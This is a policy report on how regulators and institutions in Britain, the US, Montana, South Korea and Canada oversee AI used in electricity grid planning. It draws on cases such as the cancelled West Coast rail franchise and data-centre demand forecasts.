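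Some responses to the call for input on assurance came from organisations that might provide it. The consultancy Oxera supports a framework designed for the energy market. Another consultancy, Frontier Economics (2026), sets out the evidence that Ofgem could expect from companies, and tests its approach on cases where AI benefits people in general but harms an individual. A new power line that lowers everyone's bills but crosses one family's farm would be such a case. Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, says internal audit gives boards independent assurance that controls are well designed and work in practice. Auditors could establish that nobody had recorded the screening rule, or that the planner had never failed a forecast, but they would need help from power engineers to judge whether 40 megawatts of data-centre demand was plausible.

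All three have a professional interest in more assurance, just as Energy UK's members have an interest in less enforcement. But the case for firmer expectations doesn't depend on their word, because Ofgem itself found that the industry has no shared view of what counts as sufficient evidence. Until it has one, even a careless utility can say that it follows the guidance.

Ofgem could make oversight more enforceable without prescribing which AI models companies use or how they use them. It already controls how much network companies may recover from customers for their investments, and it separately assesses the system operator, NESO. The Treasury has its own guidance on model quality. When a company asks to charge customers for a substation that an AI forecast helped to justify, Ofgem could require it to show which options its software discarded and why, what the forecast would be without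 speculative data centres, and how many deliberately planted errors its planners caught. The company would have to provide this evidence before building, so that unsatisfactory answers could still stop the project.

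## What do the United States and other countries require?

The United States has no general law like the EU AI Act that specifies who must oversee AI in infrastructure. Whether anyone has to oversee a planning model depends mostly on who uses it. Federal agencies must follow rules that cover some planning. Private utilities, which supply most Americans with electricity, receive a good deal of advice and are subject to a few state laws.

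The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Fines can exceed a million dollars a day. None of the standards seems to deal specifically with AI, but they apply whether or not a utility uses it, and some cover planning. In 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but it is not binding and concerns the people who run the grid minute by minute rather than those who plan it.

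### Advice written for control rooms

The most detailed federal advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), has the same focus. Operational technology means the hardware and software that control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the principles with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The principles are voluntary.

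CISA sorts uses of AI by their distance from the equipment, from level 0 (sensors and valves) to levels 4 and 5 (the corporate network). A planning office is at levels 4 and 5, and most of CISA's advice concerns the lower levels, though some of it is still useful to planners.

The advice on keeping a human in the loop depends on whether the AI acts or only recommends. If it acts, a problem can escalate before operators notice, so CISA suggests adding points where a person must step in, for example when a reading passes a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees. If the AI only recommends, the owner can put its recommendations through the procedure engineers already use to review changes. The growing city's forecast of 130 megawatts is only a recommendation. But the existing procedure there is the planner's approval of a site, and she can follow it properly without learning that the software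 dropped the customer contract.

CISA also wants owners to decide in advance when they would stop relying on the AI and return to conventional automation or manual work. A utility could return to a traditional forecast, but it would need a trigger it can measure before 2034. It could use the share of past data-centre applicants who later used their connections. If that share fell well below the one assumed in the AI forecast, planners would set the AI forecast aside until someone had corrected it.

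CISA advises that logs should show an AI's inputs and outputs, with the time of each, and identify the AI separately from any person or ordinary machine. Such logs would help with EPRI's experimental assistant Raphson, whose agents repair simulation models between an engineer's two reviews. The engineer could then list every change the agents made to a generator's data. CISA also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It is unclear whether editing the grid model behind a reliability study is close enough to a safety decision for this warning to apply.

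CISA illustrates its advice with an invented company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk the company lists is that someone might replace equipment too early; it doesn't list the risk that the software misses a failure. Its measures of success are 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs and 10 percent better equipment effectiveness. A missed failure would eventually show up in the downtime figure, but none of these measures whether staff catch the software's mistakes.

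*Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced in April that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would adapt its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure. It lists eight examples of AI systems, including autonomous vehicles and agents that respond to cyberattacks. None forecasts long-term demand or chooses what to build. NIST has asked infrastructure operators to submit other uses and point out gaps in existing guidance, so planners could still get planning uses included.

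### What federal agencies must do

Federal agencies have firmer duties under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, and they had a year to document their compliance. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on, among other things, critical infrastructure or public safety. Certain uses are presumed to qualify, including the design, construction or testing of public infrastructure that would pose a significant safety risk if it failed. The memorandum therefore covers some planning decisions directly, while the European Commission's draft guidelines mostly do not.

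The memorandum is also stricter about human involvement. AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, and agencies must consider risks from AI that only informs someone. They must also consider cases where nobody can readily tell that a decision took place, such as when the software "silently declines to take an action". A screening tool that drops an option without notifying anyone fits that description.

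The memorandum defines agencies to include government corporations and independent regulators. It should therefore apply to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that supplies power to about ten million people, and to FERC if it uses AI in its decisions. These duties would not apply to a neighboring private utility, even if it bought the same forecast.

If a federal power agency, rather than the city's utility, were planning the substation and the forecast counted as high-impact, the agency would have to test the forecast under realistic conditions. If the vendor kept its code secret, the agency could run test data through the software and examine the results. It would then have to write an impact assessment covering the forecast's purpose, expected benefits, costs and possible harms, and whether the data suited the purpose. That would include explaining why a list of applications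 was a suitable measure of future demand.

A reviewer within the agency who did not help develop the AI must then look for gaps in the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk. This is not fully independent challenge, because the official can read an objection and sign anyway, and the reviewer is not guaranteed separate data. Still, an investigator in 2040 would find the official's name and any objection on file, which is more than most utilities could provide.

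After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train and assess its operators periodically, and provide human oversight suited to the use. The memorandum doesn't specify how many errors the operators should catch. It gives people affected by AI-supported decisions access to human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", which might help a family whose land a federal siting tool had picked.

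An agency can avoid these requirements in several ways. It can say that the forecast was only one input and so not a principal basis for the decision. The agency makes this judgement about itself, whereas in the SCHUFA case Europe's top court looked at how lenders actually used the credit score. For a use on the presumed list, an official must write down the reasons and the agency must publish a summary. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations, but must recertify each waiver every year. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, although a pilot forecast could still help justify a permanent substation.

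### Scaling safeguards to consequences

Utilities outside the federal government can use the *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), which tries to match safeguards to the harm an error could do. Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research centre, designed its five-step method for grid operators. The utility identifies a problem, picks a use of AI from a catalogue, assesses its own readiness, plans the project and then chooses controls. Jones, Stewart and colleagues stress that the method isn't a compliance checklist.

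The workbook includes several questions that suit planning: what the AI decides and what people decide, when the AI should stop and alert someone, how the utility would detect a wrong output, and whether qualified people have enough time for the AI project. The question about wrong outputs is hard but useful for a 2034 forecast, because waiting until 2034 to find out is a bad answer. Comparing earlier applications with the connections customers actually used would be better.

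The way the method measures consequences works less well. The utility scores nine kinds of harm from 0 to 5 and adds them up:

total = lost service + outage length + safety + equipment damage + privacy + data loss + cost + reliability record + reputation

A total of 0 to 15 means low risk, 16 to 30 medium and 31 to 45 high. The workbook requires the deeper analysis, with its questions about who decides and how to detect errors, only for medium and high risks.

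In an invented example, the utility might score the harm from a forecast that is too low as 4 for lost service, 3 for outage length, 2 for safety, 1 for equipment damage, 3 for cost, 4 for the reliability record and 3 for reputation. The total is 20, a medium risk. A forecast that is too high causes no outage, so only cost and reputation count. If they score 4 and 2, the total is 6. Those two scores can add up to no more than 10, even if the error bankrupts the utility and ruins its reputation.

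The forecast as a whole would probably get the deeper analysis because of the blackout risk, but the screening tool might not. If the utility regards the tool as software for comparing costs, it will score the tool as low risk and give it the least scrutiny, even though the tool removed the customer contract. Adding scores also gives less weight to the gravest harms, since a possible death with no other effects contributes only 5 points.

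The catalogue that comes with the method rates each use at one of four levels. Power-flow and connection studies rate High, the second-highest level, because a wrong study could lead a utility to approve a connection that overloads equipment or to build too little. Tools that predict outages to prioritise grid spending rate only Moderate, partly because, according to Jones and colleagues, engineers will review the predictions extensively before the utility commits money. Predictive maintenance, which can also inform investment, rates Low, again partly because engineers review the results.

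The rating is circular because a utility is supposed to use it to decide how rigorous its safeguards need to be, but it is already based on the assumption that one of those safeguards, human review, works. The mammography experiment gives good reason to doubt that assumption. A utility would do better to rate a tool as if nobody reviewed its output, and then lower the rating to the extent that its reviewers have shown they can catch errors.

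The catalogue also has gaps. The workbook lists load forecasting and capacity planning among the business functions that AI could improve, but the catalogue's only grid-forecasting entry covers minutes to days ahead, and there is no entry for siting. A planner would have to rate a forecast for 2034 herself. A utility can also stop before choosing its controls, because that step is in the second phase, which is optional according to Idaho National Laboratory.

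### Montana's missing shutdown duty

State law could make some of this compulsory. The best-known attempt, Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, mainly limits the government's power to restrict private computing, but it also adds a requirement for AI systems that control critical infrastructure.

Legislators narrowed the duty as the bill moved through the legislature. Montana Legislature's *SB 212.1* (2025), the version first introduced, provided for a full shutdown of the AI and required the deployer to consider what disruption this might cause. Deployers would also have had to review and test a policy every year, with a fallback that let them run the facility without AI. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, an amendment removed the requirement to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount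 of time".

The title of the final bill, Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), mentions only a risk management policy. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), that policy must be reasonable and take account of guidance such as the latest version of NIST's framework. The deployer develops it "after deploying the system", so the AI may already be running the facility when the deployer starts writing the policy.

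The annual test would have been a more useful model for planners than the shutdown switch, because a planning office that had to work without its software once a year would find out whether its staff could still plan without it.

Neither version would have covered the substation forecast. The forecasting system counts as AI under Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions*, which includes any machine-learning system whose predictions or recommendations can influence physical environments. But the duty applies only where AI controls a facility "in whole or in part", and influencing whether a facility gets built is hard to describe as controlling it.

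The Act could also hinder better rules. It defines a "compelling government interest", which can justify restricting private computing, as an interest of the highest order in protecting the public that cannot be achieved by less restrictive means. Its examples include ensuring that an AI-controlled facility has a risk management policy but not checking an AI forecast, though the list is open-ended.

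If Montana's utility commission told a company to test its planners with planted errors before using an AI forecast, the company might argue that this restricts lawful computing. The commission could answer that the company may run any forecast it likes, and that the commission is only deciding what evidence it needs before customers pay for a substation. The commission's argument seems stronger, at least if the commission ties the test to the company's request for money and doesn't ban the software.

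Other states have considered similar laws. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, in the version a House committee reported, combines limits on regulation with risk management policies for AI-controlled infrastructure. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that New Hampshire's bill went to interim study and did not become law. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reported that South Dakota was considering a bill and that Idaho's had failed in committee.

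### South Korea and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates by sector. It lists energy supply, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport among the areas in which AI can be "high-impact". AI in these areas qualifies only if it can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. "Energy supply" is broader than the EU's "safety component", and a vendor would struggle to argue that a forecast of electricity demand falls outside it. The vendor could still argue that a demand forecast for 2034 has no significant effect on anyone's safety. It can ask the science ministry to decide whether its system is high-impact.

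The Act requires businesses that provide high-impact AI to manage its risks, explain its results as far as is technically possible, have people supervise it, and document that they have done so. These duties fall on companies that develop AI or use it to offer a product or service. A utility that buys a forecast for its own planners may therefore count as an ordinary user, which would leave the planner's side of the work largely unregulated. A company that ignores an order to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars), a trivial amount for a company building substations. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year.

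Canada requires more human involvement in automated decisions whose effects are more serious and lasting. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions. A department completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels, from Level I, where the effects are minor, brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are very serious, irreversible and permanent. The software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and people must also intervene at specific points before then.

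Reversibility is a better measure for planning than Cognito's total, because building a substation is hard to undo even if it endangers nobody. Canada's scale also counts harm to economic interests, so the risk of building too much could in principle place a decision higher on it.

The directive's scope is narrow, though, because provinces regulate most of Canada's electricity supply and a utility isn't a federal department. The directive might apply if a department used AI to assess the utility's application for a permit. Even then, its main requirement is that a person make the final decision, which the planner in the growing city already does. She would gain more from the requirement that experts review higher-level systems before launch and that the department publish its assessment.

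### One forecast under different rules

The city's forecast would face very different demands depending on where the utility is and who owns it.

| Instrument, and whom it binds | Does it cover planning? | Who oversees, and what must they be able to do? | What evidence? | What if oversight fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC white paper: nobody | No, real-time operation | No binding duties | None required | No penalty |
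| CISA's principles: nobody | Only by analogy | Operators and engineers validate outputs, intervene, work without the AI | Logs of inputs and outputs | Return to conventional methods, as advice |
| M-25-21: federal agencies | Yes, for some high-impact uses | Trained operators interpret the output, an uninvolved colleague reviews, an official accepts the risk | Tests, impact assessment, signature | The agency must stop using the AI |
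| Cognito workbook by Jones and colleagues: nobody | Yes, with gaps | The utility decides, guided by questions about override and trust | Scores and worksheets | The utility decides |
| Montana's Act: deployers of AI that controls critical infrastructure | No | Nobody specified | A risk management policy | No duty to return to human control |
| South Korea's Act: AI businesses | Possibly, through "energy supply" | People supervise high-impact AI | Documents on safety measures | Corrective order, then a small fine |
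| Canada's directive: federal departments | Only administrative decisions, such as permits | A person makes the final decision at the top two levels | Published assessment, expert review | Internal measures, and applicants can challenge the decision |

The consequences of a failure, if there are any, usually fall on the software or its vendor and leave the planning decision in place. If a US federal agency stops using a flawed forecast, the substation it approved remains, and fining a Korean vendor doesn't reimburse electricity customers. Only Canada's directive clearly lets someone challenge the decision itself, and that person is normally the applicant, who wants the permit, rather than the customers who will pay for the project.

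American state utility commissions can act more directly, by refusing to let a utility charge its customers for spending they judge imprudent. They don't need an AI law to ask how a forecast treated speculative data centres. But a refusal after construction only moves the loss from customers to shareholders. To prevent the loss, a commission, like Ofgem, would have to ask about the forecast before the utility builds.

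## How do planning institutions already check their models?

Regulators who question a forecast before construction would be extending an old practice. Engineers have long risked their licences when they approve designs, governments appoint people to check analysts' work, and opponents dispute utilities' models in hearings. These checks apply whether or not a model uses AI, but they developed around models that a person could open, rerun and explain.

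### The engineer's seal

US states require a licensed engineer to seal (stamp and sign) many engineering documents. Engineers may seal only work over which they had "responsible charge". In North Carolina, this means that they controlled the work directly, had authority to change or reject it while it was in progress, and can answer questions about the engineering decisions, according to the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026). A state board can discipline engineers who break the rule, so this is one of the few forms of oversight that carries a personal penalty.

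The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has an ethics board that gives opinions on invented cases. In NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an engineer whose mentor has retired uses AI to draft both a groundwater report and plans for changing the infrastructure at the site. The engineer checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and omit safety features that local regulations require.

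The board accepted that the report had stayed under the engineer's direction and control. It criticised the engineer, though, for uploading the client's data without permission and for missing citations. But it found that the engineer had not kept responsible charge of the plans, so it was unethical to seal them. The board saw no general duty to tell the client about the AI, but favoured disclosure when AI plays a large part in the work.

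NSPE's definition of responsible charge requires active involvement from conception to completion, and explicitly rules out merely reviewing a document that someone else has prepared. Taken literally, the definition would exclude even a meticulous check of an AI-drafted design, although the outcome seems to depend on how carefully the engineer checked each document. The board's comparison of AI with an intern suggests that an engineer could comply by setting guidelines and constraints before the work starts, challenging the recommendations, and accepting the result only after understanding it.

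EPRI's experimental assistant Raphson would meet part of this standard, because an engineer approves the scope of each study. But its agents then repair simulation models on their own, and some repairs are engineering decisions. In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) holds engineers completely responsible however much AI they use. It also tells them to keep records of the inputs and outputs of their work, to show that they were in charge of it. Records alone wouldn't solve the problem of volume, because an engineer with 19 minutes for each of 5,000 studies can hardly be involved in any of them from conception to completion. If state boards enforce the definition, it will limit how many studies one engineer can seal.

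The rule's main weakness for planning is that it applies too late. An engineer seals the drawings for the substation, but probably not the forecast that justified it or the shortlist that left out the customer contract. Many states also exempt utilities' own staff from licensing. After a gas company's faulty plans led to explosions in Massachusetts in 2018, federal accident investigators urged states to end such exemptions for gas projects, and Massachusetts did. NSPE (2023) wants to extend professional standards to the people who design, develop or oversee AI that directly affects public safety. That might cover a vendor's modellers, who at present can know that a forecast is weak on data centres and leave the planner responsible for it.

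### A rail franchise that passed its reviews

The British government's rules for checking models grew out of an expensive failure that involved no AI. In January 2012 the Department for Transport invited bids to run trains between London and Glasgow for more than 13 years. Bidders offered the government annual payments, and a company that promised too much might abandon the contract when revenue fell short, so the department wanted the parent companies of risky bidders to guarantee a loan.

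When the UK Department for Transport opened the InterCity West Coast franchise competition, it had no method for calculating the loan it might require from bidders. According to the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), the department reused a model designed for internal discussions about protecting operators from a weak economy, and did no extra quality assurance for the new purpose.

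The model gave its results in 2010 prices, but officials treated them as if they already included future inflation. They calculated a loan of £252 million for one bidder, First Group, when the figure after inflation was about £355 million. They also used inconsistent assumptions about how strongly revenue responds to economic growth: in the model, a 1 percent fall in national income cut revenue by about 1.4 percent, but the department used 1.8 percent when it adjusted the bids. Ernst & Young, working for the Laidlaw Inquiry, estimated that using 1.8 percent throughout, the chance of a default could be around 30 percent, compared with the department's target of 4.4 percent.

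A committee of senior officials then overrode the model. It asked Virgin for a £40 million loan when the calculation showed that Virgin needed none, and it cut First Group's loan from £252 million to £190 million, after allowing for £10 million of equity in the bid. The department had told bidders that it would use the model, so substituting the committee's own judgement treated them unequally and made the award harder to defend in court.

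Plenty of people had looked at the competition, or at the model behind it, by then.

| Who | What they did | Why the errors survived |
|---|---|---|
| Department staff | Reviewed the model internally | Nobody recorded a model audit |
| Internal auditors | Examined governance | Managers didn't invite them to review the live competition |
| Major Projects Authority | Spent three days on documents and interviews, and gave a green rating | The review wasn't meant to test the modelling |
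| Atkins, technical adviser | Adjusted the bids for risk, and raised concerns at least three times | It had no role in setting the loans |
| Eversheds, legal adviser | Questioned the committee's approach within days | It understood that the department wouldn't reopen the decision |
| Grant Thornton, accountants advising on rail franchises in general | Showed how sensitive such loans were to the department's assumptions | It had only an indirect role in this competition, and the department didn't rely on its report |
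| The minister | Approved the award | Officials' papers misdescribed how they had set the loans |

The department found the errors only while preparing its defence against a legal challenge from Virgin, and cancelled the competition in October 2012. UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition* puts the direct cost to taxpayers at at least £50 million. The National Audit Office concluded that senior managers had been too reassured by reviews with a limited scope. Virgin did not have the model, so it could not have pointed to the inflation error, but its lawsuit gave officials a reason to check their work as an opponent would.

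### Separating the analyst from the checker

A government-wide review of modelling followed and led to a guide to analytical quality assurance. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), applies to government departments and the public bodies they sponsor, so private utilities need not follow it. The guide divides the work among a commissioner who asks for the analysis, an analyst who does it, an assurer who checks it and an approver who signs it off. One person may hold several roles on a small job, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. A committee can fill a role, but one individual must be accountable for it.

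Several of the rules would have helped with both the franchise and the substation. Anyone who reuses a model should confirm that its method and assumptions suit the new purpose. A forecast trained on household growth would need that check before a utility applied it to data centres. The analyst should also keep a log of assumptions that records the effect of each one, who made it and who signed it off. In the growing city, the log would show who decided to count all 40 megawatts of data-centre applications. Analysis can also carry a "sunset date", after which nobody should use it. That would suit a forecast based on a list of applicants that changes every month.

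The guide treats AI as a "black box", along with any proprietary model whose workings the user can't see. It therefore puts more weight on the design of the analysis and on having subject experts test the output.

The rule on independence is about people and doesn't require them to use separate data, although the Government Analysis Function lists comparison with independent sources as one possible check. AI widens this gap. If the analyst asks a language model to write the forecasting code and the assurer asks the same model to review it, two people have signed, but the same blind spot may have affected both the code and the review. The log could record which AI tools each person used so that an approver could see the overlap.

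Departments should also publish a list of their business-critical models every year, but they can leave out a model for reasons such as commercial interests, which might apply to a vendor's forecast. The guide's most promising example comes from the energy department, which trains staff on a model with errors deliberately added. The department could use the same model to measure how many errors its checkers catch.

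### Challenge with the power to change the model

US bank supervisors expect the people who test a model to be able to get it changed. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies in April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about changes throughout its life. These experts need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to have an effect. The 2011 version named incentives alongside competence and influence, which was useful because an expert with plenty of standing may still want the project to go ahead.

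By this standard, the rail franchise lacked effective challenge. Its critics, Atkins and Eversheds, had expertise and some independence, but neither could make the department recalculate the loans.

In its guidance, the Federal Reserve also asks banks to look at risk across all their models, including reliance on the same data or assumptions. A utility that did this would list every study that uses its register of data-centre applications, so it would know which to rerun if the register proved inflated. Supervisors accept that a bank may never see the code of a model it buys, but still expect it to understand the design and the development data, and to compare the output with what happens. A bank learns within a few years whether borrowers repaid, but a utility has to rely on intermediate checks, such as how many past applicants used their connections.

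The guidance has the best definition of challenge, but it isn't enforceable, even against banks. It also currently excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, though these tools are the hardest to challenge. It would cover a machine-learning forecast used by a bank, but not a tool like Raphson. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies expect to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

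### Opponents who can rerun the model

Utilities in many US states must regularly file a resource plan for meeting demand over the next ten to twenty years, and must open a rate case to raise rates. Where the state commission treats these as contested proceedings, consumer advocates, large customers and environmental groups can take part. They can demand the utility's data, question its witnesses under oath and, often after signing a confidentiality agreement, run the planning model with their own assumptions.

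In the growing city, a consumer advocate could assume half the data-centre demand, put the customer contract back among the options and show that the contract would be enough. The advocate might find this when the planner didn't, because the advocate is free to choose the options and has a client who wants to pay less. This is the closest planning comes to independent challenge, although an advocate can change the plan only by persuading the commission.

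A vendor that treats its forecast as a trade secret could prevent the rerun. English courts have decided both ways on whether fairness requires access to a model. In *Bushell* (1980), the House of Lords held that objectors to two motorways had no right to cross-examine officials on the government's method of forecasting traffic, which it regarded as national policy. In *Eisai* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that the body advising the health service on medicines had acted unfairly by giving a drug company a read-only copy of its cost model, and had to provide a working one. A vendor's forecast for one city isn't national policy, so *Eisai* seems closer, though the company in that case was defending its own product. American commissions can simply give little weight to a forecast that nobody outside the utility could test.

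Access doesn't help much if the results change from run to run. Suppose AI agents study the same grid upgrade ten times and put its cost at anywhere from £36 million to £44 million. An opponent who reruns the study and gets £38 million hasn't shown that the utility's estimate is wrong. The utility can solve most of this problem by keeping the agents' final input files. Established software does the electrical calculations, so anyone with those files can repeat the calculations exactly. They can also compare the files with the original grid data to find what the agents changed.

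Volume is harder to deal with. A utility could answer a request for information with thousands of AI-generated studies, more than a consumer advocate with two analysts could read. The advocate can also use AI to search the studies or rerun them in bulk. This may be one of AI's better effects on planning, since the cost of modelling has kept many groups out of these cases. But if both sides and the commission's staff use similar language models to summarise the file, they could all miss the same assumption.

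Some planning rules let other utilities critique a planner's work. NERC's main planning standard requires transmission planners to send their annual assessment to neighbouring planners within 90 days and answer documented comments within another 90. A neighbour might recognise a data centre that has applied for a connection in both areas, though the standard doesn't require anyone to check for duplicates. Another NERC standard requires planners to compare their grid model with the grid's real behaviour at least every two years, which tests the electrical model but not the demand forecast.

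FERC's Order 1920, as issued in 2024, requires regional transmission planners to look at least 20 years ahead, using at least three plausible and different scenarios, and to repeat the exercise every five years. They must also re-evaluate a selected project in some circumstances, such as when its costs rise far above the estimate. These requirements protect well against relying on a single forecast. However, if one AI tool writes all three scenarios, they may differ in fuel prices and weather but share the assumption that every data centre gets built.

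Environmental review can bring back a discarded option, because a US federal agency must normally consider reasonable alternatives to a project. But the agency compares alternatives that meet the project's stated purpose. If the purpose is "to provide 30 megawatts of new capacity", the review excludes the 15-megawatt contract for the same reason the screening software did. In the European Union, developers must describe the reasonable alternatives they studied, but it is debatable whether that includes an option that software rejected in a fraction of a second.

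When a planning model is disputed in court, judges mostly ask whether the agency considered the relevant matters and explained its reasoning. They rarely settle the dispute by examining the model, so they are more likely to catch an unexplained assumption than a wrong one. In 2025, the US Supreme Court told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies on environmental reviews.

### Scrutiny after the decision

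Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) plans and operates the electricity system, and Ofgem grades its work. NESO has been replacing a first-come, first-served queue for grid connections with one that favours projects that are ready and needed. Ofgem's *End-scheme assessment of NESO's BP3 performance* (2026), published in September, covers the year to March 2026. Ofgem found that NESO had missed deadlines, set unclear priorities and sent developers inaccurate offers, but did not attribute any of this to AI.

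Developers had complained about connection offers long before Ofgem, the regulator, published its findings. In pv magazine's *UK grid connections reform mishandled, regulator finds*, the head of the trade body Solar Energy UK said some offers were wrong and some were millions of pounds higher than expected. Ofgem drew on such complaints through surveys, a call for input and an independent panel. Developers quickly notice a wrong connection offer because they have to pay it, but a wrong long-term forecast doesn't prompt such complaints in time to correct it.

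Ofgem also criticised NESO's longer-term planning, and those criticisms are more relevant to models. NESO had run extra sensitivity analysis, which tests how results change when assumptions do, but some of it seemed too weak to inform funding decisions. Delays in getting data from the companies that own the lines may have contributed, and they left others little time to comment before NESO finalised the results. NESO also had no formal process for controlling changes to the assumptions in its national plans, which will matter more if software starts to update forecasts continually.

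Ofgem's overall verdict was that NESO "met expectations", since it had delivered or made enough progress on seven of its eight objectives. The eighth was connections reform, which Ofgem called critical. NESO must consider the assessment when it sets senior pay, but a single grade can hide a serious failure. In *Reflecting on Ofgem’s assessment of NESO’s performance*, Morrisey gave NESO's response and stressed the overall result. According to pv magazine, Morrisey accepted that the reform had been harder than it should have been, but called it a shared endeavour of the government, Ofgem, the network companies and NESO. The work was shared, which makes it difficult to say who should answer for a wrong connection offer.

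### Distrusting the overseer

The legal scholar Johann Laux, who co-wrote the criticism of the EU AI Act's rule on automation bias, has proposed organising oversight around distrust of the people who do it, an idea taken from democratic theory. Constitutions don't assume that officials will be wise or honest, so they limit terms of office, divide powers and let courts overturn decisions. Overseers of AI may also be incompetent or have bad incentives, so Laux suggests six principles: they should justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively, hold limited powers, answer to courts and other bodies, and work transparently.

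Planning institutions already let opponents challenge much of their modeling. In a contested rate case, the utility must justify its forecast in public to people who want it to lose. This approach fits the experimental evidence because it doesn't depend on finding a reviewer who is immune to automation bias. It also counters the planner's incentive to finish projects on time for a bonus, which Article 26 of the AI Act doesn't address, by giving someone with different incentives a chance to object.

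Laux's principles of collective decision-making and limited terms look weaker after the rail franchise. The department made its decisions through committees whose members kept changing. Only the chair and one other member attended both meetings where a senior committee considered the award. Limited terms can also destroy knowledge. The department had four permanent secretaries (its most senior official) in two years, and the National Audit Office thought such turnover made long projects harder to manage. The same problem could affect a substation, which can take eight years to plan and build. It would be better to rotate the people who challenge the forecast while keeping one named owner for the decision, as the government's guide does for each role. A named owner also makes it easier to trace responsibility when a committee has approved the plan.

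Distrust also takes time. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outside team needs three months to rerun the city's forecast. The work costs £0.5 million, and the delay adds £1.2 million in expected costs because the substation might not be ready for the peak. If the rerun shows that the £6 million contract is enough, the utility avoids a £40 million substation and saves £34 million. The rerun is worthwhile if the chance of that result is above 5 percent:

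(£0.5 million + £1.2 million) ÷ £34 million = 5 percent

Nearly a third of the forecast peak comes from data centres that may never arrive, so a 5 percent threshold is easy to meet. For a £300,000 cable upgrade, the same procedure would cost more than the project, and a utility that required it for every connection would delay the power plants and batteries that the grid needs. Opponents may also use the procedure to delay a project, since a rival or a hostile neighbour can gain from the delay even if the forecast is sound. A commission can limit this by setting a deadline for reruns and requiring opponents to state which assumption they dispute.

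## How would oversight work for a data-centre connection?

Suppose a developer asks the growing city's utility for 300 megawatts to run a new data centre. The existing substation can carry only 100, so the utility would have to build another. Before it does, someone has to judge whether the data centre will be built, study how it would affect the grid, choose a site for the substation, obtain permits and commit the money. AI can inform all of these steps, and a single bad assumption can affect them all.

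### Why the demand is so hard to forecast

Developers often apply for more connections than they need. Suppose this developer is certain to build one data centre and has applied to three utilities that suit it equally well. Each utility sees a serious company with money and a plan, but has only a one-in-three chance of getting its business. If all three put the full 300 megawatts into their forecasts, the region will plan for 900. *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that applying has cost developers almost nothing until now.

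Forecasts and requests for new electricity demand are already very large. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, cites a PJM forecast that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres. AES Ohio, a utility in the region, expects 6.3 gigawatts of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak. ComEd, which serves Chicago, told PJM to expect 11 gigawatts more by 2040, up 6 gigawatts from the figure it submitted a year earlier. In Texas, large customers had asked ERCOT for more than 200 gigawatts by the end of 2025, although the state's grid had never served much more than 85 at once.

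Timing is uncertain too. Gayed estimates that a data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build. The grid equipment to serve it can take years. PJM's transmission owners told FERC that many data centres start with far less demand than they eventually reach. A substation may therefore be only half used for years without anyone knowing whether the forecast was too high or demand is just growing later than expected.

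A forecast of peak demand also doesn't cover how a data centre behaves from one second to the next. Data centres have equipment that switches them to backup generators when the voltage dips. This protects the computers but suddenly leaves the grid with more power than it needs. On 22 July 2026, data centres drawing nearly 3.9 gigawatts switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance. PJM (2026) called it the largest such transfer in its history and said it had managed these events safely. NERC has analysed many similar losses of demand since 2022. According to NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), planning studies hadn't predicted them. So a planner could be right about the 300 megawatts and still approve a connection that makes the grid less stable.

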